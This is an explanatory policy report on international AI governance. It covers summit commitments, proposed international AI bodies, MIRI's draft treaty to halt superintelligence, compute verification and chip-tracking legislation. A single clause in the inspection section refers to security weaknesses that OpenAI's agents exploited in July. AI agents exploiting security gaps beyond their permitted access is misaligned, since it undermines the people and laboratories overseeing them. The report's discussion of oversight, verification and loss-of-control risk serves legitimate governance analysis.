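- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have a way to interrupt their operation.
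- Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.
- Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

The repository could be the most useful part because, unlike the audits under the White House Accord, it would let rivals see how careful each company is. This would only work if companies don't label every embarrassing result sensitive.

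The French presidency's announcement gives no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets, and said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed (dpa-AFX). If the EU made this a legal condition, the principles would become binding on any developer that wanted to sell there, even one that had moved to a country with laxer rules.

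### The request from Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres asked states to develop "within the next year a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risk, with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). But the call he issued at the close of the summit asks states only to begin discussions.

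Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what the framework should include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put these into practice. Guterres wants national systems to use the same terms and produce comparable assessments, rather than have identical rules everywhere (WAM (2026)). A test in Japan could then be useful to an official in Kenya, who might otherwise have to repeat it or do without.

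The framework would not be a treaty, so a government could endorse it and still leave its developers unregulated. It might later become the basis for a treaty, as the 1963 principles on outer space did after four years. Both superpowers wanted that treaty, whereas Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had made any commitment at Bridgetown.

Funding is also uncertain. Guterres has proposed a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the summit's declaration names no donors. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate the framework and pay for it.

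## Proposals for an international AI body

The framework that Guterres wants by late 2027 would need someone to write its standards, compare test results and detect when a country ignores the rules. Researchers and AI companies have proposed dozens of new international bodies for this kind of work. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) surveyed the literature, found 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies that would divide much of this work among them.

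Most proposals borrow their design from an existing organisation.

| Function | Precedent | What an AI version would do |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing scientific agreement | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assess the research on AI's risks and benefits |
| Setting standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Write minimum safety rules for all countries |
| Certifying states | ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering | Check that each government enforces the rules |
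| Inspecting | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Send inspectors into laboratories and data centres |
| Building AI jointly | CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, a satellite consortium | Pool money, chips and researchers in one project |

Both works also discuss bodies that would share AI's benefits with poorer countries. Maas and Villalobos add forums for political agreement and bodies that would respond to emergencies. One precedent for handling emergencies is a 1986 convention that requires states to give early notice of a nuclear accident.

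Later work has moved from choosing one precedent to combining several. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that many researchers now think copying any single institution is inappropriate, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers four approaches together: national regulation, an inspection agency, a non-proliferation treaty and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Combining them makes sense because they depend on one another. An inspector needs a standard to check against, and governments won't agree on a standard until they roughly agree on the danger.

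### A climate panel for AI

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. After its scientists write a report, governments approve the summary line by line. Any change must be consistent with the full report, so a government can soften the wording of a finding but not reverse it. The procedure is slow, but it means governments have already accepted the same facts when they later negotiate a treaty.

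The UN's scientific panel, which began work in 2026, already fills this role for AI, but it has far less research to assess, and companies hold much of the evidence on the risks of frontier AI. Ho and colleagues note that a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers and was the work of 234 scientists from 66 states. Maas and Villalobos cite a further objection from the researcher Roberts, that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international climate assessments.

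The IPCC also takes five years or more to complete a full assessment, by which time the AI models it described would be obsolete. Short reports like the UN panel's September brief on AI agents avoid that delay, but the panel would still need the right to request test results and incident records from companies.

### Certifying states

ICAO, a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards for aviation and audits governments rather than airlines. It can't ground an aircraft, so national regulators enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight doesn't meet ICAO standards. China and the EU have related policies.

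*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would work in a similar way. It would cover only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

Suppose Country X is home to one frontier developer and applies for certification.

1. The IAIO sets the standard. Trager and colleagues suggest that each state should license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Their example thresholds are 10^24 operations for a model, a hundredth of the usual American figure, and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre.
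2. Country X passes a licensing law and sends the IAIO evidence of how it works.
3. The IAIO checks both the law and its enforcement. It finds that the regulator has six employees and has never visited a data centre, so Country X fails.
4. The IAIO offers help. It can train the regulator's staff or monitor the developer itself, while Country X remains responsible for penalties.
5. If Country X still falls short, its trading partners restrict trade under their own laws.

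Those partners could refuse to import the developer's models or any product that contains them, such as a phone from Country Y with an AI assistant from Country X. They could also stop selling advanced chips and AI models to Country X. Trager and colleagues think trade law's exceptions for safety and national security permit these restrictions, as long as they aren't disguised protectionism.

Whether the threat works depends on where the developer earns its money. If it earns $7 billion of its $10 billion annual revenue in certified states, and complying with the standard would cost it $1 billion a year, it would lose far more from the trade restrictions than from better regulation. It would then probably lobby its own government to hire more inspectors.

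Aviation gives some reason for optimism. Trager and colleagues report that worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts also contributed to the fall. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. That suggests trade and financial pressure can change laws, but nobody knows how much those changes have reduced money laundering.

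The comparison with aviation is weakest for border checks. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can see which country it comes from, but a company in a certified state could download a model from Country X, fine-tune it and sell it under another name. FATF can rely on banks to check their customers, and cloud companies could similarly check developers that rent chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that developers with their own chips use no such intermediary.

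The IAIO would also have to compare very different kinds of rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) draws on documents as varied as the United Arab Emirates' ethics principles, India's governance guidelines and a Dubai financial district's certification rules for autonomous systems that process personal data. Judging each country's results would be fairer than comparing texts, and FATF already assesses whether each country achieves 11 defined outcomes.

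A milder alternative is to certify AI systems instead of countries. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that accredited private bodies issue certificates that other countries recognise, so that a company wouldn't have to repeat a test in every market. This would be easier to start because no government would have to declare another's regulation inadequate. But if developers chose and paid the certifiers, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors, the certifiers would have the same reason to be lenient.

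### If a major power stays out

Trade restrictions put less pressure on a country with a large home market. If the developer in the example earned $9.5 billion at home and only $500 million in certified states, leaving those markets would cost it less than complying. A ban on chip exports would hurt the developer more, but only until its own country could make good chips. The ban would also be much weaker if the United States were the country outside, because American companies design the leading chips.

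Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a state that kept importing AI from uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Most international agreements depend on some government being willing to punish violators, but under this rule violators would be punished unless governments agreed to prevent it.

The same rule could bring down the system if a major power left. If the United States withdrew, every certified state would have to stop buying American AI or lose its certificate, and a country whose banks and hospitals ran on American models might prefer to lose the certificate. Each departure would shrink the certified market and give the remaining states less reason to stay. Trager and colleagues accept that a key state's exit could start such a cascade, and that the agreement might then survive only in a weaker form without compulsory enforcement.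 It would be safer to begin with that weaker form and make enforcement compulsory only after the largest markets had joined.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for a stricter international authority, which could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict how companies deploy their models (quoted in Maas and Villalobos). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a later proposal, made by Robinson in 2025, for a UN-convened agency. The United States and China would begin negotiating it immediately and establish it in an initial form by 2028.

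Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, argues for an international body on grounds of fairness. He asks why the other 191 states shouldn't have the assurance that Britain and the United States get from their voluntary testing agreements with developers. This is a good argument for sharing test results but a weaker one for an agency with enforcement powers, since the testing he describes is voluntary.

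The IAEA's basic method is to count nuclear material. If a plant starts the year with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships 70, it should have 30 left. If inspectors find only 22, 8 kilograms are missing, which is about what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb.

This method doesn't work for model weights. A developer that copies its weights still has the original, so the inspector's count stays the same. An inspector who finds one copy also can't tell how many others exist.

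Chips are a closer equivalent to plutonium because they are physical objects and two developers can't use the same capacity at once. Inspectors could count them to calculate the most computation a country could carry out. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. A country with only 1,000 of these chips couldn't train a model that required 10^26 operations within a year, so inspectors could largely leave that country alone.

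Inspectors would learn much less from counting chips in a country that has a million of them. Those chips could be used to train a frontier model, forecast the weather or answer customers' questions, and all of these uses might be lawful. A data centre is therefore not suspicious in itself, unlike weapons-grade uranium, which has few civilian uses. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips had been used for, which is the main technical problem for any treaty that limits training.

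The IAEA is also a difficult model to copy because of whom it inspects. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily at sites they choose. An AI agency with the same rule would inspect Brazil and Kenya but not the United States and China, where the leading developers are. To cover those developers, the agency would need both countries to accept mandatory inspections, which the nuclear powers never had to do. Trager and colleagues add that the nuclear powers share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else, while the leading states' interests on AI are less aligned.

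The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took decades to become effective. States founded it in 1957, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and it gained its central role in verification only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It gained stronger inspection powers in 1997, after its inspectors had missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. It reported North Korea to the Council in 1993 and 2003, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

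An AI agency could start with an easier task, advisory missions like the IAEA's, in which outside experts review how well a country protects its nuclear sites. Maas and Villalobos cite a suggestion by Stewart to learn from these missions. A similar team could check a laboratory's locks, access records and network barriers without seeing the model's weights. Such visits might have found weaknesses like those that OpenAI's agents exploited in July, and a government could invite a team without waiting for a treaty.

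### The failure of the Baruch Plan

Some proposals go beyond inspection and would give one international body a monopoly on dangerous AI. Their main precedent is a failed American plan from June 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. The US delegate, Bernard Baruch, insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations.

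The United States offered to give up its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan got no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. An AI monopoly would raise the same problem. If China had to stop training frontier models while American companies kept theirs, Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the agreement was meant to preserve the American lead. If the United States had to hand over its best models first, Congress would probably refuse. Historians disagree about whether any plan could have succeeded in 1946, when Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb.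 The failure therefore doesn't prove that a better sequence of steps would fail today.

Current advocates draw different conclusions from this history. Daniel Dewey has suggested a joint project with a monopoly on hazardous AI, similar to Baruch's proposal, but concedes it may be politically intractable. Andrea Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility and depend on a global moratorium on large training runs elsewhere. Ho and colleagues take up the idea of sharing a dangerous technology through a common institution, with a Frontier AI Collaborative that could offer states access to safe AI if they agreed to stricter regulation. That would give states without frontier developers a reason to join, though the Collaborative might spread models that people could misuse.

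### Building AI together

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" propose very different institutions. CERN's member governments share the cost of particle accelerators that none would build alone, and its scientists publish their results. LAION, an open-source AI group, wants a similar public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project that would instead focus on making AI safe, with its own computing power and access to companies' models.

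CERN's openness is a poor fit for frontier AI because a paper on how to train a more capable model, unlike one about a new particle, could help someone build a weapon. A safety project could publish its methods for detecting deceptive behaviour and keep its models secure. Ho and colleagues warn that such a project might struggle to get access to the best models and could draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them most.

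The research group Forethought prefers Intelsat as a model in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which it describes as work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The United States and its partners created Intelsat in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. Members voted according to their shares, and the United States at first held 61 per cent. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes.

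Forethought's project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to chip production. Members would agree to train models using more than 10^27 operations only with the project's approval.

| Shareholder | Share |
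|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone and block any decision. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

The two-thirds rule may restrain the United States less than it appears to. Companies could buy non-voting shares. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The real check would then be the requirement that six founders agree, which Forethought's draft treaty text omits and any serious version should restore.

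Forethought adds physical checks in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six founders would have to agree to decrypt the whole. The encryption would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. A government that seized the data centre while the model was running might not need the other founders' agreement.

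The United States also had a stronger reason to share satellites than it would have to share AGI. An international telephone network needs ground stations in other countries, while an American AGI would work without foreign partners. Forethought replies that the chip-producing countries could threaten to withhold essential equipment, and that partners would bring money and talent.

China could buy a minority stake, but it would have to accept limits on its own frontier training and leave the United States in control. Countries that refused to join would lose all AI-related trade with members. The Soviet Union declined to join Intelsat and in 1971 founded a rival network, Intersputnik, with its allies. That did little harm, but a rival AGI project would bring back the race that Forethought wants to end.

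### Secrets, votes and power

| Model | Members | How it decides | Who sees company secrets | Enforcement | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Nearly all states | Consensus | Nobody, unless companies volunteer them | None | Mainly scientists, through their influence |
| ICAO, as in the IAIO | States that choose to take part | Not settled, perhaps with seats for leading AI states | National regulators | Members restrict trade | States with large markets |
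| IAEA | States that join the agency | A board with seats for leading states | International inspectors | Referral to the Security Council | Permanent members of the Council |
| CERN | Governments that pay | One vote per state | The project's researchers | None | Few, unless the project has a monopoly |
| Intelsat, as in Forethought's plan | Nine founders and later investors | Votes by share, plus founders' consent on major decisions | The project and its contractors | Limits on outside training, and loss of AI trade | The United States and the project's managers |

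Certification protects company secrets best. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, American officials would inspect American companies, and the IAIO would inspect the officials' work. Secrecy matters because an algorithm that made training ten times more efficient might fit on a single page, and an inspector could remember it. The plan's weakness is that other countries would have to trust the American officials. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared self-inspection to a lift with a safety notice reading "the owner of the house has inspected it". The IAIO could ease this concern by sending observers to some national inspections without giving them access to the weights or code.

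Voting rules involve a similar compromise. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten states most advanced in atomic technology, and the IAIO could reserve seats for the leading AI states. Powerful states might refuse to join without this influence, but it would give the most say to the governments whose companies the body was supposed to control. Requiring separate majorities of the leading AI states and the other members would let either group block rules that mainly served the other, though it would also slow decisions.

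A monopoly on AGI carries the greatest risk of abuse, because whoever controlled the single project might control the most powerful technology in the world. A monopoly would make a pause easier, since the project could stop without losing ground to a rival. But Forethought would have the project fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. Anyone who thinks the main danger is that nobody can yet control such a system therefore has a strong reason to prefer certification or inspection.

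American opposition to a global regulator makes international inspection of American laboratories unlikely for now. A smaller group of states could begin certifying one another's regulation, but Ho and colleagues warn that such clubs may find it harder to recruit other countries later. Britain could raise the idea in 2027, when it will put AI at the centre of its presidency of the G20 group of major economies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). A club without the United States would have to decide whether to refuse American AI, which few of its members could easily do without.

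## A treaty to stop superintelligence, and how compliance would be checked

A treaty to stop the development of superintelligence would depend mainly on the United States and China, because most frontier developers are there. An agreement between the two countries could stop most of the work, but a treaty that either refused to join would achieve much less.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a worldwide halt. They present it as a long-term goal and accept that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. They published a conference version in July 2026.

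The halt could last for decades. It is meant to give researchers time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Governments might lift the restrictions after researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence.

### What the agreement would forbid

The agreement would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models, many of which took more than 10^24 operations to train, but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

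The limit of 10^24 operations is very strict. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is a hundred times higher, and the Act regulates models above it rather than banning them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was still near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

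A Brazilian hospital group that wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations would send its code and an estimate of the total computation to a new Coalition Technical Body, and let the body's staff examine its data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the data centre and check that the code used only approved techniques. Inspectors from both countries would have to agree in writing before training began, although the technical body could make approval easier for medical projects.

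Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors, unlike officials enforcing the proposed US ban, would rarely have to decide whether a system met the definition. This makes the rule easier to enforce, but it also means that the rule forbids many harmless models.

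### Who would be in charge

MIRI's researchers also worked on *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training limits but would give the work to an International Superintelligence Agency.

| | Scher and colleagues | International Superintelligence Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
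| Council decisions | Consensus | Usually a majority |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | Approved if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, though it can extend the deadline |
| Inspection of a suspected secret site | Needs consensus | Needs a majority |
| Information about declared training runs | Goes to the United States and China | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |
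| Restricted research | Work that would materially advance superintelligence or weaken verification | Any improvement in frontier methods, and all AI research outside machine learning |

The first version is more realistic about power, since neither the United States nor China would let a majority of other states decide what its developers may do. But its consensus rule is seriously flawed because either country could veto an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the inspections are modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Copying that rule would greatly strengthen the agreement.

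### What a small hidden cluster could do

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would take 1.56 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years, to perform 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume that the chips run at 50 per cent of capacity and use less precise numbers, which roughly doubles the chips' speed.

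Larger clusters would reach the limit much sooner. The table gives both estimates and when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 at 40% | Scher and colleagues' estimate | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2, for clusters just above this size |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
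| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |

Authorities would find most clusters shortly before their owners could complete a forbidden run. The exception is the largest size, data centres with 100,000 chips, but these are also the hardest to hide. The treaty text sets a faster schedule than this, giving countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above the 16-chip limit. It should probably set a later deadline for small clusters, because otherwise every country would be in violation when the 120 days ended.

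A hidden cluster of 16 chips is not a great danger at first, because it would take about 500 years to train a model that requires 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American bills. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued during the halt, the same chips could train far more capable models.

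| Years of further progress | Time to match a model that takes 10^24 today | Time to match a model that takes 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1 | 20 months | 165 years |
| 3 | 67 days | 18 years |
| 5 | 7 days | 2 years |

After five years, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would need only about 4 × 10^21, too few to require reporting. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2. The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Limits on chips can therefore work for decades only if research on better methods also slows.

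### Checking compliance, layer by layer

Yonadav Shavit published an early plan for verification in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training, and inspectors would compare these copies with the developer's record of the run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks, based on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and information from staff. They cautioned that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, examined how states could check compliance with several kinds of agreement even if one party intended to cheat.

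Scher and colleagues combine many of these ideas with older methods from arms control.

| Layer | What it can reveal | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Who bought the chips | Yes, but no international body collects them |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Where large data centres are | Yes |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has | Yes, in nuclear and arms control |
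| Slow connections between chips | Whether the chips can train a large model | The equipment exists, but states haven't used it to check a treaty |
| Records of computing jobs | What the chips did | Mostly designs |
| Security features in chips | Where chips are and what they do | Basic features exist, but not ones that could resist a government |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Yes |

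Inspectors could follow each new advanced AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, because few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Taiwan's disputed status complicates inspection, although Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. China is also developing its own chip supply chain.

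Older chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025, a wide range that reflects how little outsiders know.

Satellite images can help inspectors find large data centres because AI chips use so much power. An Nvidia H100 chip uses 700 watts, a little over half the average power use of an American home. A data centre with 100,000 of them therefore needs at least 70 megawatts, along with large power lines and cooling equipment that are visible from space. The images work well for sites with at least 10,000 chips, less well for sites with about 1,000, and hardly at all for a cluster of 16, which needs only about 11 kilowatts.

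**Chip use.** Inspectors also have to find out what the chips are used for. With 2025 methods, chips had to exchange much more data to train a model than to answer customers' questions, so inspectors could require connections between chips to be too slow for training. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its training producing answers.

Inspectors could also ask the operator to record every computing job, then rerun some of the jobs themselves to see whether the results match. If 1 per cent of the records were false, rerunning 100 jobs chosen at random would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one false record, and rerunning 300 would give them a 95 per cent chance. But inspectors might learn a company's methods or see its customers' data, so they would need to rerun the jobs in a secure facility that neither side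 could use for spying.

**Features inside chips.** Chips that could report their own use would greatly reduce the need for inspectors to visit data centres. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of little progress by late 2025. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres continuously. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

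**Inspections.** A country would have to open a suspected secret site to inspectors within 24 hours of the council's request, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. The deadline is short by diplomatic standards, but the council would still need to know which sites to have inspected.

**Whistleblowers.** People are the best source on small secret projects, which satellites can't find. If 100 people know about a project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will report it in the first year and a 95 per cent chance within three. The chance is lower if everyone fears the same punishment, so the agreement would forbid retaliation and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad. After the Soviet Union joined the Biological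 Weapons Convention in 1972, it secretly ran a huge weapons programme, and the West learned much of what it knows about the programme from scientists who defected. But the first of them left only in 1989, so a determined state can keep such a programme secret for many years.

These methods are more reliable combined than separately, but they would often fail together, because a government running a secret project also controls its sales records, electricity data and workers. The American and Chinese intelligence services would have to provide much of the independent evidence.

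The hardest problem may be AI that does research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models probably couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence, so they focused on preventing new training. In November 2026, METR found that AI had probably caused most of the recent acceleration in its measurements, which makes their assumption less safe. Inspectors would now also have to check what companies were using existing models for, which is harder and more intrusive than checking whether a company is training a new one.

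### Chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon require some of the tools that a treaty would need, though for a different purpose. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers circulated language from four chip bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, for this year's defence bill.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Sellers would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it shouldn't. A computer in a known place could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This would help officials notice that a shipment meant for Malaysia had arrived somewhere else, though it wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

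Such tools are already spreading, though no law requires them. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to verify the location of its chips. Existing enforcement is slow. The Department of Commerce investigated Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, for months over suspected smuggling before restricting its access to American technology on 23 November 2026.

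According to Lau and colleagues, the updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Inspectors would then have fewer advanced chips to find in China. But a permanent ban also gives China more reason to make its own chips, which American companies couldn't track, and leaves the United States with less to offer in negotiations. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, countries that joined could normally buy AI chips from one another. Congress could keep that option open by letting the president lift the ban for a country that accepted inspections.

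### Restricting research

The agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as better AI chips and ways of training models outside monitored facilities. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

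Monitoring researchers is more feasible than it sounds, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people are essential to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a promising idea may need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which would make the project very hard to detect.

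Critics can fairly call this censorship. A mathematician who found a faster way to train neural networks might have to hide the result, even if she wanted to use it to predict floods. American law has restricted some information about nuclear weapons since 1946, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether these restrictions are constitutional when a private citizen produces the information. The government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

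Scher and colleagues reply that capability comes from both computation and better methods, so limiting just one would only delay the danger. Their calculations and the figures for the 16-chip cluster support this. A short halt could probably work without research controls, but a halt lasting decades would require some limits on what scientists may publish.

### Responding to violations

A country that suspected another of a violation could demand an explanation within five days. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the council could impose extra monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could take what the agreement calls a "Protective Action", such as sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Members could also take such action against countries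 that never joined.

The council couldn't formally find that the United States or China had broken the agreement, because either would veto the finding. Only the threat of retaliation would restrain them. That threat is hard to believe between nuclear powers, since bombing a data centre near Shanghai or in Texas could start a war, which would be far more certain to kill people than a suspected training run. The threat is also legally doubtful, because the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and a forecast that a model may become dangerous is not one.

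The response would also have to be quick. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a country that openly broke the agreement could use 100,000 H100s in a registered data centre to reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. If it took the full five days to explain itself, the others would have about a week to act. Destroying chips and closing the factories would lengthen this warning time to perhaps a decade, but people would also lose the use of existing AI. As a less drastic option, the two countries could install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips.

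Any member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite UN sanctions, so a major power would probably ignore this condition.

### Whether rivals would join and keep their word

The argument that the United States and China would accept such a treaty and comply with it needs four premises:

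1. Leaders in both countries come to believe that superintelligence would endanger them even if their own side built it.
2. Each country can detect a violation by the other in time.
3. Each can respond strongly enough to make cheating pointless.
4. Together they can persuade other countries to join or prevent them from building superintelligence.

The first premise matters most. Suppose a leader values a superintelligence that his country controls at 100, losing control of it at −1,000, and keeping the treaty at 0. If he puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent, a secret project is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, and he has no reason to start one. At 5 per cent it is worth 45, so he does have a reason. Leaders who accept the higher estimate mainly need assurance that their rival is also holding back, like the companies that match each other's level of care, but only detection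 and punishment will stop leaders who accept the lower one.

Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. Neither government acts as though the risk is that high. Trump also believes the United States is far ahead, which makes a freeze less attractive to him. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement.

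Detection looks feasible for large data centres but doubtful for small research projects. The treaty would be fairly safe from secret defection as long as building superintelligence required enormous clusters. It would become much less safe if someone discovered a method that worked without them, and the treaty's members might not know about it.

Arms control gives some reason to think rivals can keep such promises. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles and to let inspectors watch each other's former missile factories for 13 years. The treaty worked for decades despite deep distrust between the two sides, though the United States withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia was violating it. A superintelligence treaty would be harder to verify, because computations are harder to count than missiles. Each side could also survive the other's cheating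 on missiles, while a failed superintelligence treaty might leave no chance to try again.

The United States and China could probably stop most other countries from building superintelligence for a while, because few countries can make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next country would need a couple of years to catch up.

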